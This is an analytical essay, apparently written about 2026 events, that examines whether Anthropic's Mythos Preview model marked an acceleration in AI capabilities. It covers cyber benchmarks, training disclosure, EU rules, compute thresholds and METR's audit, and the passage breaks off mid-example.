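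Some people nevertheless argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this partly to confusion between two versions of the model. Some testers had an early version very close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing participants received a much stronger one in April. In AISI's first evaluation, the model never finished a second simulated network, but the April version later finished it in three of ten attempts. That difference could be luck, but Epoch AI's wider comparison also puts the April version well ahead.

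Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, so its pretraining was probably complete by then. If so, some of the later version's improvement in exploit development came from further post-training. A comparison of the model with GPT-5.5 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which version of Mythos Preview was used.

Saturated benchmarks also made the difference hard to see. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems that Anthropic used, in all ten attempts. No model could have scored higher, and a somewhat weaker one might have scored nearly as high. The difference became clear only when researchers released harder benchmarks.

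A large number of attempts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts at building exploits for an outdated version of Firefox, but almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models, so its lead does not depend on them alone.

### Finding new flaws

When Epoch AI wrote its review in June, it knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May.

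The timing fits Mythos Preview's release, but spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme. A simple way to see the problem is:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

The May figure is 3.6 times the baseline. If spending also rose 3.6-fold, the model need not have found more flaws per dollar than earlier models. Returns probably diminish as the easy flaws run out, so spending would have to rise more than 3.6-fold to produce the same result. Without the organisations' search budgets, the counts can't show how much of the increase came from the model.

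Firefox is a partial exception, because its developers were already using AI before Mythos Preview and its counts cover that period. Wiblin reports in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Firefox had about 25 security fixes a month in 2025. This rose to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, with a new scaffold and Claude Opus 4.6, and then to 423 in April. Wiblin concludes that the scaffold and Mythos Preview were both large factors.

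This is reasonable as a rough guess, but both steps changed more than one thing. The first combined a new scaffold, a new model and help from Anthropic's security team. In the second, the model changed and the amount of searching probably rose too. By Wiblin's count, the scaffold accounted for 271 bugs in April, most of them found with Mythos Preview. That leaves about 150 fixes from other work, more than twice the monthly total in February and March, so that work had apparently grown too.

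The evidence from curl, a widely used library for transferring data, counts against a jump. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had.

Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. But curl may have had hardly any flaws left to find, in which case a good searcher and an excellent one would get similar results, as on a saturated benchmark. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is also limited evidence, because recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program.

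Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. Both save human time, so they could matter a great deal in practice even if the model found no more flaws on a fixed budget.

A later test suggests that the gain in finding flaws may be larger than this. Anthropic gave its models about 830 starting points in open-source software, with no hints about where the flaws were. Claude Opus 4.8 caused at least a crash on 38.5% of them, Claude Opus 5 on 79.4%, and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 80%. The set of targets was fixed, so the spending surge cannot explain the difference. But Anthropic designed the test, and a result for Mythos 5 is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview.

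### The break in the overall trend

Anthropic's second claim rests on its own version (AECI) of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places many models and benchmarks on one scale. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests connect Anthropic's private results with the public ones, so AECI scores cannot be compared with scores on the public index.

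To look for a change in pace, Anthropic fitted two lines to its record-setting models, much as Epoch AI had done, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for two of them:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
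| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, but the later one more than doubles when the breakpoint moves by one model. The reason is that the same jump is spread over a shorter time. If the second line starts on the old trend and ends at Mythos Preview, then:

ratio = 1 + d / (s × t)

Here d is Mythos Preview's distance above the old trend, s is the old slope and t is the time since the breakpoint. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a later Anthropic system card that puts d at about 5.8 points, and s is about 1.3 points a month. If the breakpoint is Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 1 + 5.8/2.6, or 3.2. If it is Opus 4.5, released about four and a half months before, the ratio is 2.0. Anthropic's ratios differ from these because its fits also use other models, but they are also higher for the later breakpoint.

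The jump is better described by the distance itself, 5.8 points, which is about four and a half months of progress at 1.3 points a month. This is within Epoch AI's interval for the cyber benchmarks, so the leap in cyber skills may largely reflect the same general improvement. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's trend includes other companies' models. Claude Opus 5's results also suggest that such skills can arise without special training. Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, yet it produced 99 complete exploits on a benchmark where Opus 4.8 had produced two.

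The size of the bend is uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could determine its score precisely. Anthropic reports that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but also concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and methods. The evidence for an upward bend is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

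### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to make public, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers some more information.

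This statement addresses a narrower question than what caused the jump. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, so the company needed to know whether AI assistance was responsible. "Human research" rules out AI assistance, but it could mean a better training algorithm, better data or a way to train a larger model successfully. The word "identify" also means there could be other causes.

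Outsiders can partly check the claim about AI assistance. Suppose that the overall speed-up is a fixed power of the gain in researchers' productivity:

overall speed-up = (productivity gain)^k

Anthropic's staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company thinks doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or 40-fold, which implies a k of about 0.19. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress 1.75-fold, which implies a k of about 0.40.

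But Mythos Preview could not have helped with most of its own development, so the relevant productivity gain is the one from earlier models. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate of a twofold gain for Opus 4.6. That yields an overall speed-up of 1.14 with Anthropic's k and 1.32 with Greenblatt's, both well below even the smaller ratio of 1.86. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 only 19 days before the first version of Mythos Preview entered wide internal use, although staff presumably had access to it earlier. Todd suspects that researchers overestimate their productivity gains, which would make AI's contribution smaller still. Even without the withheld details, we can therefore conclude that AI assistance is unlikely to have been the main cause.

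### Rival explanations

The most popular alternative explanation is an unusually large training run. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Price is weak evidence of size, because it also reflects demand and the company's profit margin. Greenblatt guesses that training took about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, this is roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute for leading models, so the run may have been unusually large only by Anthropic's standards.

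Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that the new model was weaker, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the earlier trend, and so was Opus 4.8 in May. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* takes the Opus 4.7 result as a sign that Mythos Preview is above the trend because of its extra size.

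This is the best public evidence for scale, but size may not be the only difference between the two models. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic scaled up pretraining, improved it, or both. If Opus 4.7 came from an older pretrained model, it lacked both the extra size and any new pretraining method. The two causes could also interact, since a better method may have made the larger run worthwhile.

Opus 5 complicates the argument that size explains the jump. In July it became the first Opus model above the old trend, at about the same level as Mythos 5. If Opus 5 is no larger than earlier Opus models, extra size was no longer necessary to reach that level. Better methods or training on outputs from Mythos models could explain this. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, which has access to internal data, is confident that faster growth in training compute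 does not explain Anthropic's wider acceleration.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Todd notes that it had been behind on the public index, and an outside estimate puts Mythos Preview roughly on the trend for the whole industry. But that estimate converts Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so it is not an independent measurement. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also found that one older model's score in the conversion did not match its public value. Even if the estimate is right, catching up only makes the jump less surprising, because Anthropic still had to change its compute, data or methods to catch up.

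Anthropic may also have optimised its models for the kinds of tasks in its internal tests, if only by choosing training methods that scored well on them. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than the public one. A model that improved mainly on such tasks would look exceptional on Anthropic's index but ordinary on the public one. AISI's results show that at least the cyber gain extends beyond Anthropic's own tests, but they can't establish the size of the overall jump.

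Finally, Mythos Preview could have been an outlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* called this likely in April, when only one point was above the line. Later models have made it much less plausible.

### What the later models imply

Anthropic's later system cards give these scores:

| Model | Released in 2026 | AECI score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 |
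| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each system card, so small differences between rows mean little. In September, for example, the recalculation lowered Opus 5 to 160.7 and Mythos 5 to 159.5. The first two scores come from the same calculation, so they are the best pair for testing whether the faster pace continued.

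Mythos 5 came out about two months after Mythos Preview. Over that time, the score should have risen by 2.7 points at the old pace, or by 5.0 or 11.6 points at the faster paces in Anthropic's two fits. It actually rose by 2.4 points, and the top of Mythos 5's interval is 6.5 points above Mythos Preview's score. This is strong evidence against a lasting fourfold acceleration, but the interval is too wide to rule out a pace 1.86 times the old one.

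Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in June, arguing that if the gains had fed into later models, Mythos 5 should have been further above the trend. In September, Anthropic described the jump as a one-time event that had raised the whole trend line. The scores support this better than they support continued acceleration, but they cover only five months.

Three later models also scored above the old trend, so Mythos Preview's score is unlikely to be a fluke. Their scores count against Todd's suggestion that the model had begun to learn general skills that would make progress faster and faster. A one-off jump like this could come from a larger class of model, a single research advance or optimisation for internal tests. The last is possible because Anthropic scored all four models on much the same set of tests.

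### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To separate the effect of scale from that of better methods, Anthropic could compare the old and new training methods at both the old and new amounts of compute, which requires four scores. It already has models for two of them, the old method with less compute and (if the methods did change) the new method with more. It could get the third by training a smaller model with the new method. The fourth, for the old method with more compute, would cost as much as training another Mythos Preview. Anthropic could instead estimate that score from a scaling curve of smaller models, provided that it published how far it had extrapolated.

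Just knowing the training compute and pretrained model behind each release would help a great deal. If Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview used the same pretraining method, comparing them would mostly measure the effect of scale. If Opus 5 used the new method at the old size, its position above the trend would be evidence that the method caused the gain, unless its training data also included a Mythos model's outputs.

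Outsiders could test for optimisation by writing new benchmarks that Anthropic had never used to guide training. These would need to include tasks unlike those in the internal index. If Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 shrank sharply on the new tests while both models still had room to score higher, much of the AECI jump would be due to the choice of benchmarks. Outsiders would also need to run other companies' models under the same conditions, to see whether Anthropic had moved ahead of its competitors or only caught up.

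The test is much cheaper to run for finding flaws. A software developer could give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same code, scaffold and budget, have the same experts check the reports without knowing which model wrote them, and count the distinct real flaws. The developer should repeat this at several budgets, since an older model might find just as many flaws at ten times the cost. The code should also have been searched less thoroughly than curl, so that it still has flaws to find.

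## Why published results rarely settle the cause

Few developers publish comparisons that could separate one cause from another, and Anthropic's silence about the advance behind Mythos Preview is normal for the industry. A company usually changes training compute, data, training method and scaffold together from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but doesn't estimate how much each investment contributed.

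Testing every combination of old and new would take eight trained models, each run in both scaffolds. The company has usually built two of the eight. Of the six missing models, three would need the new amount of compute and three would need the old amount.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites estimates that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in April 2024. Training a leading model then cost about $100 million, and models in development would cost about $1 billion. At those prices, the six missing models would cost:

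3 × $1 billion + 3 × $100 million = $3.3 billion

Cost therefore explains why nobody runs the full experiment, but not why developers publish so few of the small experiments they already run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models). The team used small experiments to set learning rates and choose the mixture of training data before the main runs. Larger companies presumably have many such results. Small ablations do not always predict what happens in large models, but publishing existing results would add little expense.

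### What developers disclose

The table compares what Anthropic discloses in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 with what the K2-Horizon team discloses:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No figure | Parameters and training tokens, which are enough to estimate it |
| Data sources | Broad categories, such as public web text and private datasets | The pretraining data itself, and code to regenerate later data |
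| Teacher models | Synthetic data from unnamed models | The code that produced the synthetic data |
| Leakage checks | On some benchmarks | A description of the filtering, and data that anyone can search |
| Scaffold | Named for most agent tests | Evaluation code |
| Attempts | Usually five per task, sometimes more | Evaluation code |
| Ablations | Tools, reasoning effort and teams of agents | Models of several sizes trained on the same data |

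OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is even vaguer about training. Its training section mentions "diverse datasets", filtering and reinforcement learning, but names no sources or teacher models and gives no compute figure. Newer releases have not changed the pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary for Anthropic's November model and earlier ones.

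Anthropic's test results illustrate how much an outsider can infer about a capability gain without information about training. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Both models ran in Claude Code with ten attempts per task, and the standard error of each score was about 4 points. Chance or extra attempts are therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

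The gain was also unusually large for this pair of models. In log-odds it was 1.2, compared with 0.56 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has more general engineering and science tasks, and 0.13 on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions, answered here without tools). This suggests that Anthropic improved something specific to scientific work by agents. The cause could be practice on similar tasks or a reinforcement learning method that suits them. Readers would need information about the training data to tell which.

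### Two audits of disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about topics that included training data and training compute, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

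The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the test changed, as it does in many benchmark comparisons. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators, added companies and gathered the information themselves for six companies that had not submitted reports. The added companies cannot explain why Meta's own score fell by 29 points or OpenAI's by 14, but harder indicators could. AI21 Labs is a clearer case of declining transparency, because it disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025.

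Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoided this problem by applying the same 24 indicators to 41 open-weight model releases. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, disclosure about pretraining fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's score dropped from 6 to 3 across its releases. Only two of the 41 releases met the requirement for training compute, and none met the one for overlap between training and test data.

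These requirements are strict enough that a developer can get no credit for reporting chip-hours without enough detail, or for checking overlap on only some benchmarks. The lack of compute figures is also less serious than it looks, because 37 of the 41 releases gave the size of the training data, which is enough to estimate pretraining compute if the number of parameters is known. The contents of the data can't be estimated this way, and only three releases adequately described which subject areas the data covered.

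### Test settings that change between releases

Even detailed test reports can be hard to compare. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, collects developers' self-reported scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 90.6%, Claude Opus 5 89.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8%. The review warns against comparing these scores because the scaffolds differ.

The earlier model in a comparison may have changed too. OpenAI says its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. It also warns that safety scores from its previous system cards are generally not comparable with new scores, because the graders, datasets and policies have changed.

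More recently, safeguards have also complicated attribution. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Because the weights are identical, new training can't explain the difference, though chance may account for part of it.

Safeguards can also distort comparisons between old and new models. On AutomationBench, a set of professional tasks, the score rose from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic counted a task as a failure when safeguards interrupted Fable 5, but had another Claude model take over when they interrupted Fable 5.1. Some of the gain may come from this difference. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations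 could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because they could not readily tell whether the full model or a weaker one was answering.

### Incentives and the case for secrecy

A developer gains little by publicly investigating why its score rose. The score becomes less impressive if the cause was leakage or practice on similar questions, and competitors learn what to copy if it was a better method. In both cases the developer pays for the experiment and others get most of the benefit. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies try to avoid very low transparency rankings but lack incentives to be highly transparent. They infer these motives from the companies' scores, which cluster in the middle of the index, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

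Anthropic's results on ArXivMath illustrate the weak incentive to check for leakage. The benchmark contains 49 problems drawn from the abstracts of research papers posted in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools. Anthropic warns that its training data may include some of the abstracts, but says it did not check. Searching for 49 abstracts would presumably have taken far less effort than training the model. Developers are freer to publish evidence of leakage when it also affects their competitors' models. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, found signs of exposure in every leading model it tested, so the result did not put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

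Disclosing data sources can also bring legal trouble. Wan and colleagues note that copyright litigation over training data is advancing and that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion.

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A company may spend far more on finding a training recipe than a competitor would spend on copying it. Anthropic, for example, is concerned about competitors and restricts the use of its models for research that could help them train leading models, as Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A recipe can also include teacher models that the developer doesn't name.

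The security argument against publishing is stronger for the most capable models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company encrypts the model's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Publishing the checkpoints, or a detailed account of how to reproduce them, could give attackers the same abilities. Raw training data can also contain personal information, so privacy is another reason not to publish it.

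These arguments justify withholding weights, raw data and detailed recipes, but not the number of attempts, the scaffold or the share of a benchmark's questions found in the training data, because the last three would not help anyone build the model or identify a person. Training compute is a harder case because it shows competitors how much a company has invested, though they would learn little from a single number about how to repeat the work.

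### What EU rules require

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a provider must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than when the model enters the EU market. The template lets providers give less detail about licensed data.

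The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content*.

Training data summaries that follow the European Commission's template would not show what caused a capability gain, and the Commission did not design them to. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the template supports the enforcement of copyright and data protection law. A copyright holder mainly needs to know whether a developer used a source, while a researcher trying to attribute a gain needs to know how the model would have performed without it. A summary could suggest possible causes, for example by revealing a large collection of exam questions, but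 it would not measure their effect or separate it from the effects of compute and training methods.

The AI Office's other powers could reveal more. According to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*, it can request documents from a provider and evaluate a model with its own staff or through accredited third parties. It could in principle obtain training compute figures or ablation results this way, but the public would not necessarily see them.

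### What would help

The easiest improvement is to rerun older models whenever a test changes. Anthropic did this for OSWorld 2.0, a set of long computer-use tasks, after the benchmark's creators revised it. Under the new conditions, Claude Fable 5 fully completed 36.1% of tasks, Opus 5 completed 39.6% and Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%.

Reruns are possible only while the old model is available. DRACO, a benchmark of research questions, originally used Gemini 3 Pro to grade answers. Anthropic had to use a different grader because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available. DRACO's creators had found that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points. Developers could avoid this by keeping retired models available to researchers.

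Outside auditors can examine evidence that a company will not publish. METR received non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of AI automating research, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate. To attribute a capability gain, an auditor would need each model's training compute, the pretrained model it came from and the results of existing ablations. An auditor cannot recover the result of an experiment the company never ran, and the company may redact the auditor's findings, as Anthropic did with METR's later assessment.

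Outsiders can run the missing experiments on fully open models. The K2-Horizon team released 380 checkpoints, its pretraining data and the logs of 58 training runs. Four of the models share a training recipe and a dataset of 22 trillion tokens. Three of these have the same basic design, with about 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the differences between them before post-training come mostly from scale. The finished versions are a poorer comparison because post-training differs from model to model.

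The fourth is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4.7 billion parameters for each token. It matches the 32-billion-parameter model or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark, with about one-seventh of the pretraining compute:

32-billion-parameter model: 6 × (32.2 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

mixture-of-experts model: 6 × (4.7 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The new design's compute-equivalent gain is therefore probably somewhat below 7. But the design also makes two changes to attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, so the comparison does not isolate the gain from the mixture of experts alone.

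Checkpoints reduce the compute needed to investigate such questions. The team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion that included records of agents at work. In this second stage, it also lengthened the model's context window and lowered the learning rate. If agent scores jump during the stage, any of these changes could be responsible. A researcher could repeat the stage from the last checkpoint before it, replacing the agent records with other text. By token count, this would take about an eighth of the compute of the first stage, and less with one of the smaller models.

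## What a wrong attribution does to forecasts and safety decisions

Missing disclosure matters because different causes of a capability gain imply different futures. Forecasters assume that the cause they believe in will continue, and governments and companies act on the forecasts when they write laws or decide how often to test a model.

Many forecasters extend the trend in past scores without naming a cause. Extending the trend assumes that whatever drove progress so far will continue at the same rate. While that assumption holds, being wrong about the cause does no harm. The forecast fails when one cause runs out or another starts.

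### The same 20 points read four ways

Suppose last year's system solved 40% of the tasks on a security benchmark and this year's solves 60%. The developer used ten times as much training compute, a new scaffold and more relevant training data, and some of the tasks had leaked. Next year the developer will use ten times as much compute again and change nothing else.

If scale produced the whole gain, tenfold compute added 0.81 log-odds. Another 0.81 would bring the score to 77%. The table compares this with three other extreme cases, in which scale contributed nothing:

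| What produced the gain | Next year's model on new questions of the same kind | Last year's model today | Tasks nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 77% | 40% | Probably better on many of them |
| Elicitation | 60% | 60% in the new scaffold | Better where the same tools help |
| Narrow practice data | 60% | 40%, unless someone fine-tunes it | Little better, except on similar tasks |
| Leakage | 40% | 40% | No better |

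A forecaster who gives these readings probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would expect a score of about 65% on average. But the possible scores run from 40% to 77%, so a narrow range around 65% would be overconfident.

A forecaster who attributes a gain to leakage when it came from scale will underestimate next year's models. If the gain came from better elicitation and the forecaster attributes it to scale, they are already underestimating last year's model, which can do much more than its old score suggests.

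### Laws that use training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need the closest oversight. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. One advantage of using compute is that developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test.

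Such a threshold works well if dangerous abilities come mainly from scale. Better training methods weaken it, because each year a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. The annual efficiency gains estimated in different studies run from 1.57-fold to 10-fold. After two years, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take:

at 1.57-fold a year: 10²⁵ / 1.57² ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

at 10-fold a year: 10²⁵ / 10² = 10²³ FLOP

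DeepSeek-R1 is a practical example of this problem. It was among the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, but Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

Elicitation adds no training compute, so a compute threshold cannot detect it. Post-training does count. California includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the recitals of the EU's act also mention the compute for generating synthetic data, but not the compute that trained a teacher model. European Commission guidelines from 2025 say that, as a guide, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on R1's text takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far less than 1% of what its pretraining took, so distillation can add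 a great deal of capability while staying well below that threshold.

The EU's rule has a safeguard against this kind of error. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark results, the size of its dataset or its number of users, and the provider of a model above that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. But the Commission may overlook a small model with few users unless somebody has tested what it can do.

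### Models that improve after release

Suppose a regulator considers a score of 50% on the invented security benchmark dangerous. Last year's model scored 40%, so the developer published its weights. If elicitation produced this year's gain, the same weights now score 60%, and nobody can take them back. A safer rule would have been:

measured score + expected rise before the next test < dangerous score

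A developer who wrongly credits past gains to scale will underestimate how much a model can improve after its weights are fixed, and so will leave too small a safety margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, rose from 33% to 62.2% with better elicitation. How long the margin must last depends on how the model is released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, and a company that controls access to its model can add safeguards after each report. If the weights are published, the margin has to last as long as people use them and allow for fine-tuning by others.

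Testing a model in a weak scaffold causes a related error. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in one scaffold and 94.9% in another on the same scientific tasks. If this year's dangerous-capability test used the worse scaffold and next year's used the better one, the evaluator would understate the danger now and later mistake the higher score for rapid progress. Rerunning the old model in the new scaffold would reveal both mistakes.

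### Export controls and distillation

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The restrictions can slow Chinese developers if their progress depends on compute, but limiting access to American models' outputs may slow them more if their progress depends on distillation.

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation makes a developer's compute several times more effective. Suppose the factor is 5 and a developer has a tenth of its rival's compute. It then performs as if it had half of its rival's compute (0.1 × 5). Chip controls that halve its compute would reduce that share to a quarter, while ending distillation would reduce it to a tenth. In this example, either measure is effective without the other, because the developer's compute is multiplied by the gain from distillation.

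Without chip controls, the gap between the developer and its rival would be even smaller. But an official who thinks compute is the only input would see the developer performing as if it had half its rival's compute and might conclude that the controls had failed. An official who instead credits everything to distillation might drop the controls, which would let the developer get more out of any outputs it still collects.

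### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, the cause of a capability gain became central to a real safety decision. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, studied data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

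METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimated speed-up on Anthropic's capability index was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

The public releases fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old pace, but Mowshowitz points out that this explanation fails once the scores of internal models are added. An outsider who saw only the public models could reasonably have forecast a return to the old pace.

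METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. That fits the evidence that human research produced most of the Mythos Preview jump. METR reached its estimate partly by elimination, because it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. But that still leaves several other possible causes, including more staff, better data and more compute for experiments. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some employees put the speed-up as high as 12-fold, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

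Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other developers. That is plausible, but readers still have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

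A later experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured AI's help more directly. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment removes most confounding, but this was a pilot with a single task. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure the total effect of having AI. And faster work on one task doesn't speed up all of a company's progress by the same factor.

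### A rival explanation

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and this compute contributes to the speed-up too. It is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

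software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples the effective amount of labour while research compute stays the same, progress speeds up 1.8-fold (3^0.55). If research compute also triples, progress speeds up 3-fold, and on a log scale labour accounts for 55% of that speed-up and compute for 45%.

Whether the 45% counts as an effect of AI depends on whether Anthropic would have bought the extra compute without AI. If it bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, the whole speed-up is an effect of AI. If it would have bought the compute anyway, only the labour contribution is. For someone deciding how to slow progress, this matters less than the need for both inputs. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute, and in the example such a rule could cut the speed-up from 3-fold to 1.8-fold without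 restricting the use of AI.

### Why Anthropic's threshold depends on the cause

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research or dramatically accelerates it. AI meets the threshold through acceleration only if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress, and the doubling is plausibly due substantially to automated research rather than to factors such as more compute or staff.

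The policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such periods into one, or 9 × 9 = 81. The same total can come about in different ways:

more compute: 27 × 3 = 81

better algorithms: 3 × 27 = 81

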